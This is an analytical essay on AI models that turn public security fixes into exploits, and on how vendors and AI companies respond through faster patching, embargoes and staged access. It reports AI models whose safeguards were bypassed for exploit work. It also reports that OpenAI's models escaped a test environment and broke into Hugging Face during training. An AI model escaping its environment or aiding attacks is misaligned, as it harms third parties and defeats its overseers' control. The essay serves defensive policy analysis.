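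Firefox updates came out about a week apart. If a fix is already public when one version ships but only reaches users in the next, an attacker who needs 48 hours to build an exploit has about five days left to use it. People who update late are exposed for longer.

That $1,000 excludes preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, which included building a realistic offline test environment and running early trials. A criminal might need some of the same preparation, but only once.

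The six successes weren't independent of each other either, because every attack on the most recent versions also needed the same unpublished flaw. According to KIberblick, the model found it again in each attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Nobody has shown that a similar attack works against that version, and the researchers expect one to be considerably harder. Because GLM 5.3 had to find the unpublished flaw itself, the experiment measured more than what a model can learn from a patch.

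Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

No provider's safeguards stopped the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, had found much the same a month earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards at least 64% of the time.

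According to Antipov, Mozilla has its own signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some flaws that stronger models found and Mozilla has already fixed. A cheaper model may therefore be able to exploit a flaw it couldn't have found itself. From February to October, Mozilla released over seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Firefox 159 alone contained 167 fixes. Each fix makes the browser safer for people who have updated, but also gives attackers another clue about flaws in the previous version.

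Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to. Ament and colleagues point out that models are getting better at turning a compiled program back into readable code, and that Anthropic has shown Mythos can do this with Windows updates. Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether open-weight models can do it too.

### What Mozilla changed, and what it costs

Mozilla began releasing fixes faster months before Epoch's test. Until May, Firefox had a main release every four weeks and one planned update in between, and Mozilla told its developers that finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship. Weekly updates started with Firefox 151 (Meehan, 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). In September Mozilla also cut the main release cycle from four weeks to two, which one of its directors called an "experiment", according to TechSpot.

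A shorter release cycle leaves less time for testing. Volunteers try each version as a beta before everyone else gets it. In February, Mozilla stopped discouraging risky changes at the end of each cycle and decided to rely more on that beta period, as VanderMeulen (2026) explained in *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149*. Seven months later, it halved the cycle. Some crashes appear only after many people have used a version for a while, so more of these crashes will probably reach ordinary users. Mozilla also has to copy fixes into two older versions that it still supports, and it released updates for both on the same day as Firefox 159.

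Mozilla has gone back to withholding its regression tests until a fix ships. A regression test checks that a repaired flaw hasn't returned, so it can show an attacker how the flaw works. But outside contributors can't run the withheld tests, so they might not notice if a later change undoes the repair. Attackers also still have their main clue, the changed code, which is public. Braun and Kerschbaumer add that Mozilla keeps the related bug reports private until most users have updated, which also limits who can check the work.

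The most ambitious idea, which has no start date yet, is to stagger the fixes. Taking over Firefox normally requires one flaw in the process that displays the page and another in the sandbox. Mozilla wants to schedule the fixes for these two layers so that their patch gaps don't overlap. Reading the public code would then give an attacker only one of the two flaws they need. Ament and colleagues recommend much the same to all software makers.

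Suppose Mozilla published and shipped fixes for the page process in odd weeks and fixes for the sandbox in even weeks. A sandbox fix that was ready at the start of an odd week would have to stay private for seven more days, and anyone who had found the flaw independently could use it in that time. Bobby Holley of Mozilla says the company doesn't want to delay fixes to follow such a schedule. He also says a browser update needs several days of testing, which leaves little room in a weekly schedule to keep the two gaps between publishing and shipping from overlapping.

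Staggering the fixes wouldn't help users who are two weeks behind, because they would lack both kinds. It also wouldn't have stopped GLM 5.3 on the newest versions, where the model combined one published fix with a flaw it had found itself. The plan depends on Mozilla finding such flaws before attackers do. Its developers now check new code changes for flaws as they come in, as well as searching the old code.

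### Can projects still keep a flaw secret?

Most open-source projects can't ship every week, and many discuss a security fix in public before they release it. The discussion normally takes a few days, and a release within a week or two is considered reasonable. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps to maintain the OCaml programming language, said that within about ten minutes of one such patch going up for discussion, a website began to receive probes for that kind of flaw (Willison, 2026).

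The probes are good evidence that somebody has set up software to watch public code for security fixes. They don't show that an attack succeeded or that an AI agent wrote it. Ten minutes is far less than the 12 hours GLM 5.3 needed, presumably because testing a website for a simple mistake is much easier than breaking into a browser.

Madhavapeddy concludes more broadly that embargoes, the periods of secrecy in coordinated disclosure, protect users less than they did because coding agents can turn small public clues into working exploits. Projects therefore need to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

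Some maintainers had gone further in the spring. Willy, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued that projects should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. In his view, embargoes now harm security because they leave users exposed to anyone who happens to find the same flaw. He expects a determined attacker could find it by running a small model several times. So he merges and releases fixes straight away, leaving unnecessary details out of the description.

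One objection in that discussion, which Stanley (2026) started and later summarized, was that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find the flaw with the same model is like saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. Stanley still tells colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary. By May, maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree that keeping AI-found flaws secret had little point, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026).

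The answer depends on how soon someone else is likely to find the flaw and how soon the project can release a fix. Willy's approach makes sense for a project that can release a fix the same day. It is much riskier when several companies have to prepare their own updates, because early publication would expose all their customers. Leaving out the details won't hide much, since GLM 5.3 recognised security fixes that Mozilla had described as routine changes.

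Projects could instead keep the fix itself private until it is ready to install. In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini describes companies that sell protection against AI-found flaws by collecting findings privately, developing fixes under embargo and giving the repaired software to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public gets it. This makes their customers safer, but everyone else has to wait, including people who use the same free software and can't pay. A leak from any early recipient would put those still waiting at risk.

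### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 an embargo failed on a much larger scale. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. Because the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, were in PHP itself, a website could be vulnerable even if its own code was secure (The Hacker News, 2026).

Researchers at the security company Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August with the help of two AI models. Within two days they confirmed that it affected Drupal and WordPress, two programs that run many websites. According to their timeline, which Willison reproduced, they reported the flaws on 24 August, the PHP team acknowledged the reports on 21 September, and fixes came out on 21 October. The 58 days from report to release were within the traditional 90-day limit, but almost double the 30 days that Anthropic will allow for serious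 flaws from January.

News spread before the fixes were released, so attackers could start looking for the flaws before anyone could install a fix. A large organisation may have staff who can act on a rumour, but a small shop whose website runs on PHP might not have heard it.

Exploit attempts had begun by the day of the release, according to The Hacker News. Servers with one particular set-up were most at risk, but the PHP team said only updating would fully protect a server.

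The embargo gave the PHP team time to prepare fixes for four versions of the language and release them together. But the team took four weeks to acknowledge the reports, nearly half of the total time. If it had started sooner, it might have released the fixes before the news leaked.

### Devices that get the fix late or never

The researchers at Epoch AI worry most about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive, KIberblick reports. If a router maker takes 60 days to get a fix to its customers and an attacker can build an exploit from the public fix in two days, the exploit will work on every router of that kind for 58 days. The attacker pays for the exploit only once, so a $1,000 exploit used against 10,000 routers costs ten cents per router.

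Those numbers are invented, and the cost of attacking Firefox is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a router. But the example shows why faster releases by the original project can't solve the problem alone. They can even make things worse for devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates, since attackers can learn from every fix to a shared library about a flaw that those devices will always have. Users whose versions never get a backported fix are in the same position. Owners of unsupported devices can only replace them, disconnect them or put some other protection in front of them.

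### Faster updates and faulty ones

Other large vendors are also releasing updates faster. Google moved Chrome to a two-week cycle in September, and Microsoft announced faster updates for its Edge browser and for Windows, according to it-daily. Automatic installation removes the delay users add, but a faulty update can then reach millions of machines before anyone notices the fault.

Mozilla can respond to an emergency within hours. In 2025 it shipped a new version of Firefox 11 hours after contestants at a hacking competition had shown the second of two exploits, down from 21 hours the year before, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025). In October 2026, after someone compromised the secret keys behind eight certificates that browsers trusted, Mozilla blocked those certificates for nearly all users in under three hours, without an update or a restart,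 according to its *Protecting Firefox users following the compromise of eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026).

That method changes a list that Firefox checks, so it can't repair faulty code. Even a simple emergency measure like this can go wrong. Some Android phones didn't apply the built-in copy of the list immediately after Firefox started, and Mozilla had to release a correction a day after the affected version. This did far less harm than the outage at the US National Security Agency that officials blamed on patching.

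An organisation deciding whether to test an update before installing it has to compare two risks. Let a be the chance that attackers get in during the wait and A the cost if they do. Let q₀ be the chance that the update breaks something important if nobody tests it, q₁ the chance after testing, and B the cost of such a failure. Waiting is worthwhile only if

a × A < (q₀ − q₁) × B

Suppose a week of testing reduces the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 0.2%, and a break-in costs ten times as much as a failure. An organisation should then delay the update only if the chance of a break-in that week is below 0.08%. It is hard to be confident that the chance is that low for an ordinary browser, because exploits are cheap. The chance may well be lower for a hospital machine with no internet connection, and a failed update could do more harm there than in an office.

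Weekly updates also give a vendor more opportunities to make a mistake. If each untested update has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure, an organisation that installs 52 a year should expect such a failure about every two years. Smaller updates are probably safer than that, because they change less and engineers can trace faults in them more easily.

Vendors can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few users first and stopping if it causes trouble. Mozilla does this with the first beta of each cycle, according to its *Pocket Guide*. But when the update fixes a security flaw, those first users might include an attacker, who can study it while everyone else waits. A two-day delay would give that attacker as long as Epoch gave GLM 5.3. Attackers can reach browsers through any web page, and vendors can correct a faulty browser update within a day, so installing updates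 automatically is usually less risky than waiting. Where a failed update could stop a hospital or a factory, it makes more sense to keep the machine off the internet and test the fix first.

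## Does giving defenders the strongest models first help?

Faster updates leave attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public. AI companies are also trying to give defenders more time before the fix is public through staged access, which means letting defenders use a new model before attackers have one as good.

OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By August, two young researchers had published their own copy of the full model. The delay gave people time to study the risk but nothing specific to repair, whereas defenders who get early access to a model that finds software flaws can use the time to fix them before others catch up.

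### Who gets in, and on what terms

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access to the Mythos Preview model. According to Mosk, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and the launch partners were already using the model in March, before the announcement.

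On 2 June, about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries became eligible to join Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many of them maintain software that others rely on, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with each repair, but an organisation with few users will seldom qualify, however badly an attack would hurt those users.

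A week later Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners only, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. On 2 June the company had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release of Mythos-level abilities. By 12 June it was defending a more modest standard for Fable, under which ways around the safeguards should either be narrow or take a lot of resources to find, and monitoring should catch people who use them.

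OpenAI's Daybreak programme started with three settings for GPT-5.5: the ordinary model, that model with "Trusted Access for Cyber" for verified defenders, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber (C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”*). In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Blue and Red (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). When an ordinary user asks for help with an attack, filters outside the model screen the request, and the model's training makes it refuse many of the requests that get through. Blue removes the filters, while Red offers the Cyber models, which OpenAI has also trained to refuse less.

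According to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), Google opened its Fairwind Program to governments and trusted partners on 2 September. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives the most explicit rules on who inside a partner organisation may use the model.

| Programme | Who can join | Permitted work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Defending their own and open-source software | Anthropic's security requirements |
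| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals | Legitimate research and simulated attacks | Verification of the applicant, some safeguards stay on |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches, handling break-ins | Identity checks, monitoring, legal statements |
| Daybreak Red | Approved people and organisations | Authorised exploit building and simulated attacks | The same as for Blue |
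| Fairwind | Governments, hospitals, phone companies and other partners | Defence and academic research | Background checks, internal security staff only, no sharing or resale |

None of the three companies has set a date for giving everyone the unrestricted versions. Anthropic makes general release depend on better safeguards. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to trusted defenders first, without cyber safeguards, and told developers, businesses and consumers they would get it later, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.

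OpenAI also rates its models' abilities. A model gets the top rating, Critical, if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which gives this definition, announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out the rating for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model.

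Two days later OpenAI released Astra anyway. Organisations in Daybreak got it first, but paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days isn't long enough to repair much, so almost all the protection comes from the safeguards. The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing exploits (eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*).

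GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same Critical rating but refuses less, went to selected Red customers on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that all Red customers would get it over the following weeks. In April, Anthropic kept a whole model from the public. By autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing their strongest general models with some abilities blocked for everyone except people they had checked. Defenders' advantage can therefore now last after a model goes on sale, until someone gets past the safeguards or builds an equal model without them.

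### A government takes access away

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the country. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Its other models kept working.

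The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if its description is right, defenders make the same request every day, and a safeguard that blocked it would block repairs too.

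The law firm Greenberg Traurig saw the order as an escalation in the use of export controls that could force AI companies to check their users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). It showed defenders outside the United States that their head start depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic. The shutdown was temporary, and on 9 November Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models, which it described as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards only on Fable. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

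### Two durations

Under staged access, defenders race to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before someone else has an equal model with no effective restrictions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this limited opportunity a "defender's window".

The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that Chinese open models trailed US ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that held for Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between early August and early November. Z.ai's GLM 5.3, released in August, could already turn published fixes into working attacks in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, though its release date doesn't show that it matched Mythos Preview. The lag is probably shorter for turning fixes into attacks than for finding unknown flaws, because the model can use a fix to locate the flaw.

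Restricted rivals can catch up even faster. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first look to full control. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, according to Mosk. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, finished it in seven of ten, and the older GPT-5.5 in two (OpenAI). Ten attempts are too few to show whether Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at this test, and the companies may have run it differently.

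On this test, OpenAI was close behind from the start and had probably passed Mythos Preview within about three months. But it was further behind at exploiting flaws. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 only 40.7. A single figure for the lag in "cyber" hides differences like this. A rival's model is also less useful to most attackers if it has working safeguards, so the time open-weight models take to catch up is the better guide to how long defenders have.

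The length of the head start also depends on when each defender gets the model. Launch partners already had it in March, while organisations that joined Glasswing in June started eight weeks after the announcement. If comparable open models arrived four to seven months after the announcement, the June group had a head start of roughly two to five months.

A simple calculation shows how the two durations combine. Let L be the length of the head start and τ the average time from the start of the search until users have a fix installed. Some flaws take much longer than average. If every unrepaired flaw has the same chance of being dealt with in any given week, the share that is safe when the head start ends is

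1 − e^(−L/τ)

| Average time to find, fix and install | Safe after 4 months | Safe after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | over 99% |
| 3 months | 74% | 90% |
| 6 months | 49% | 69% |

The times in the left column are invented, but a browser that updates itself every week would plausibly be near the top and a library inside other companies' phones near the bottom. Only the ratio of the head start L to the repair time τ matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the head start. That is encouraging, because defenders can shorten repair times but can do very little about how fast Z.ai works.

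These percentages cover only flaws that the defender's search would eventually find. Suppose a quarter of the flaws an attacker's model finds are ones that search would miss, in line with the overlap between models on ExploitGym's known flaws. Then a defender in the middle row with four months' notice has closed about 55% of what that attacker can find, not 74%. Anthropic plans to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and distributing the repairs, which would shorten τ. More scanning mostly increases the overlap between what defenders and attackers find.

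### When the next model arrives

GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of 2026, after versions in April, June and August. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, again to vetted defenders first (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). New models now arrive well before open models have matched the previous ones.

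Suppose defenders get a clearly stronger model every three months and open models follow six months behind. Attackers are then always two generations behind. A defender who searches again with each new model and repairs the flaws in time can keep that lead indefinitely. A company that searches once in April, repairs everything it finds and stops keeps its lead only until the following January, when open models match the July model. After that, attackers can find flaws that the April search missed.

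Defenders need early access to every generation of models, and enough people to act on each new batch of findings. If repairs take longer than the six-month head start, some flaws in each batch will still be unpatched when attackers can find them. If new models come out more often, the head start on each stays the same, but the same maintainers have more batches to handle at once.

Defenders' lead can also shrink even if they work just as fast. If Chinese developers cut their lag behind the strongest models from six months to three, defenders who need four months for a repair would finish one month late instead of two months early. Policies that widen access one group at a time are especially vulnerable, because the last groups may get the model when attackers already have its equal.

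### Who gets no head start

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), the developer O’Shei accepts that restricting the model gives large companies time but argues that it moves the risk to others. Those companies depend on open-source projects that have no security budget. Their maintainers receive reports produced by other people's models and will later face attackers with similar models.

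Fairwind's terms show how a sensible rule can shut out volunteers. A partner may give access only to its internal security teams, and applications go through the applicant's Google Cloud account team. A library with one volunteer maintainer has no security team and may well have no cloud contract.

AI companies have responded partly with money. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, charities, open-source maintainers and operators of essential services. OpenAI also works with the security firm Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet, in which experts check a model's findings and test its patches before a maintainer sees them. According to OpenAI's site, the programme has covered 65 open-source projects and found 1,885 issues. It has produced 661 patches, and maintainers have accepted 458 of them (69%).

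That is a better record than Anthropic's, which has known patches for 12% of its reports, but the two are only loosely comparable. OpenAI's 69% is the share of patches that were accepted, and those patches equal only 24% of the issues found. OpenAI's team also covers far fewer projects. But it does the checking and patching that curl's maintainers most lacked time for. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to this kind of open-source work, far less than the billion for access.

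Hospitals can benefit from early access to the strongest models even if only their software vendors have it. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. A fix from the vendor could protect all of them. This is the best argument for starting with vendors, since a hospital with early access could find the same flaw but would usually have to wait for the vendor to fix it. Starting with vendors doesn't help a hospital with a scanner whose maker has gone out of business.

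Companies controlled from China and Russia, such as Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky, can't join Glasswing because Anthropic's terms, which excluded them before Glasswing began, still apply. People far beyond China and Russia use these companies' products. Mosk describes the result of the exclusion as an asymmetry in software security between firms in different countries.

The case for excluding these companies is that the same model can attack as well as defend, and a government could make a company hand over its access. Excluded companies also have some defence, because they get every open-source fix that Glasswing's partners publish and can use Chinese models. But the British institute estimates that they get a model of a given strength four to seven months after American companies do. Criminals can download it at the same time, so excluded companies don't get the head start that American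 vendors have.

### Leaks, jailbreaks and models that get out

Each organisation given access to a model is another place from which that access can leak. If each of 50 partners has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in during a year, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 22%. With 200 partners it is 63%. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and with that many users, somebody will certainly lose control of an account.

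A stolen account is less serious than a stolen model, because a provider that monitors use can notice odd behaviour and close the account, but nobody can take back a copy of the model's parameters. Several of the rules make sense mainly as protection against stolen accounts. For example, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak users since September, and Google requires partners to record which employees use the model.

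Google forbids partners from sharing or reselling its models. OpenAI, however, lets approved security firms build its models into products and services for their own clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI's approach reaches small organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but it relies on each firm to notice a dishonest client.

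Attackers might instead get round the safeguards on a public model. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts, which gives those customers less privacy. Unlike with an open-weight release, the provider can respond to a jailbreak. If Anthropic detects and blocks a method within a week, attackers lose access again, and defenders lose only part of their head start.

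A model can cause damage before anyone outside its developer has access to it, and vetting customers does not prevent this. During the summer, OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training afterwards and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It has since added isolation and monitoring during training, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Defenders with Red access run models that refuse very little, so they need similar precautions on their own networks.

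### Honest researchers and the safeguards

OpenAI admits that the limits on Astra will also prevent some legitimate defensive work. In its own tests, such limits appeared to greatly affect how often its models carried out requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of the requests with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

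The test covers advanced techniques, whereas Blue is meant mainly for work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches. TechRadar therefore overstated the problem when it described the test's requests as ones that defenders usually make. But someone who has to prove that a flaw is dangerous before a vendor will act may need an exploit, and for that purpose Blue offers almost nothing beyond the public model.

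Independent researchers have the most to lose from such limits. Individuals with no stated employer found over half of the published flaws in Mosk's data, but independent bounty hunters didn't get access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, some of them shifted their searches to other companies' software. Anthropic's verification programme and Daybreak are open to individuals, which partly answers this objection. But skilled newcomers with no record to check and researchers in excluded countries may still have trouble qualifying. If they can't qualify, an unrestricted open model may become their best tool, even for honest work.

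Loosening the rules would help these people, but also some attackers. OpenAI's tiers are a reasonable compromise because most defenders need to check code, which requires fewer dangerous abilities than building exploits. The tiers work less well where checking code can't be separated from building exploits, as the dispute over Fable showed.

### What early fixes tell everyone else

Early access has a drawback even when defenders do everything right. Publishing a fix ends their head start on that flaw, no matter how long others take to build an equally capable model.

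Suppose a vendor needs one month to find and repair a flaw, and its customers need two months to install the fix. If everyone gets the new model on the same day and attackers find the flaw at once, customers are exposed for three months. If the vendor gets the model five months early, it publishes the fix after one month and customers finish installing it after three, two months before attackers get the model. This would prevent all three months of exposure if attackers couldn't learn anything from the fix. But attackers who can work out the flaw from the fix can exploit it while customers are updating, which leaves customers exposed for two months.

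Early access can leave customers who never update worse off, because attackers learn of the flaw in month one instead of month five. For everyone else in the example, cutting installation time from two months to a week would help more than lengthening the head start by any amount.

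## Have attacks increased? What the exploitation records show

The companies that got Mythos Preview first began publishing far more flaws. If published fixes help attackers, attackers should then have used more of these companies' flaws. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, looked for such an increase in 177,104 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Attackers didn't seem to use any more of the companies' flaws than before. Yet since the autumn, British and American officials have warned of a wave of attacks by people using AI.

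### Thirteen firms with early access

Counting flaws before and after the model arrived wouldn't isolate its effect, because other AI tools were improving too. Mosk therefore compared 13 firms that had early access, the twelve launch partners and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from its models. If disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate, any extra growth at the 13 firms is the effect of access. The calculation covers the six months on either side of the April launch and fits the equation

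log(1 + N) = a + d + β × G

Here N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, a is the firm's usual level, and d is the effect of changes common to all firms that month. G is 1 for a firm that has access and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was 0.784, so access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. For a firm that used to disclose 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more.

The 13 firms' plain average rose by more than the estimate, from 29 to about 116. The estimate is lower partly because Chinese firms also disclosed more, and partly because the equation gives every firm equal weight, while Microsoft and Google dominate the average.

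High-impact flaws increased most, to about two and a half times their earlier number. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that a crash reveals. The firms don't seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22.

Mosk measured repair times using the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes each one after the fix. The 13 firms took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which had no access to the model, still shipped fixes for these firms' flaws within a median of one day.

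But the firms were already slow before they had the model, fixing only 28% of the programme's reports within 90 days. These figures also leave out flaws that nobody has fixed. Anthropic's partners said they had found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while the estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. The result is reassuring about the reports that vendors dealt with, but a large backlog of unfixed flaws could still be building up.

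### Where the outside researchers went

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers without that background. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working altogether.

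The change is small in absolute terms, about one fewer flaw every two years in these firms' code for researchers who had done most of their work on it. Their flaw counts were already falling slowly in 2025, so part of the decline may predate the model.

Outside reports to the 13 firms roughly tripled. Most of the increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024, some of whom presumably used public AI models. If experienced researchers really are moving elsewhere, other companies' customers get some benefit from a model their suppliers couldn't use, but those suppliers also get more reports to check.

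### A smaller share, but the same number

Mosk combined two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a larger one from VulnCheck. Before the launch, 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws had been exploited within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share, mainly because fewer flaws were already being exploited when they became public.

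A falling share could mean that attackers are losing ground, or only that the total has grown. Suppose some companies publish 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit seven, or 1.75%. If a new model helps the companies find and publish another 400 a month that no attacker ever uses, the share halves even though attackers still exploit seven.

Something like this seems to have happened. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. For this count Mosk used a different comparison group, 26 large firms outside China such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, because attackers had exploited too few flaws in Chinese software for a reliable estimate.

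The share of zero-days would have fallen even if the model had no effect on attackers. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, whereas code searches find flaws without one, so adding hundreds of these flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. If defenders were getting to flaws before attackers, the number of zero-days should fall, and so far it hasn't.

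It may be too early to expect a drop. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The 13 firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect.

A scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the extra flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones. Researchers kept publishing demonstration exploits at the usual rate per flaw, so the total rose by about two-thirds. Attackers therefore had more to work with, but the unchanged number of exploited flaws gives no sign that they used it. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. If so, AI agents that take over some of their work could remove that limit.

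Mosk concludes that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is true of the extra flaws, but nobody knows how many of them attackers would have found. In 2004, Rescorla raised the same doubt about publishing flaws.

The counts are also too small to give a precise estimate of the change. Going by the standard errors, the number of flaws exploited within three months could have fallen by about two-thirds or risen by nearly two-fifths. Mosk's claim that the counts rule out a doubling holds for the three-month figure but not for the one-month figure, which is compatible with an increase of around 160%.

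### Are Chinese firms a fair comparison?

The Chinese firms are much smaller, and five of them, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what anyone may tell organisations abroad. If the government had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have dropped and the 13 firms would have looked better by comparison.

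Mosk looked for signs of this and found the opposite. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. But flaws that the authorities kept out of every database would leave no trace.

The rise in disclosures survives most of the other checks. A pretend launch one year earlier shows no effect, and leaving out any one of the 13 firms changes the estimate only a little. Two checks do make the effect of Mythos Preview look smaller:

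- Against the 26 large firms outside China, disclosures rose by only about 40%. This comparison ends in May, because some of those firms may have got the model in June, and the increase was larger in later months.
- Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and Chinese firms couldn't use that either. Allowing for it reduces the increase due to Mythos Preview from about 120% to about 63%.

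So access to the model probably raised disclosures substantially, though its predecessor may account for part of the increase described as "more than doubled".

The comparison is much weaker for attacks. In the months studied, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, against 59 at the 13 firms. Evidence of an attack appears a median of 175 days after publication for Chinese products, but typically by the day of publication for the 13 firms. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese routers. Compared with the 26 other firms, the fall in the exploited share is statistically significant over three months but not over one. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", which seems right.

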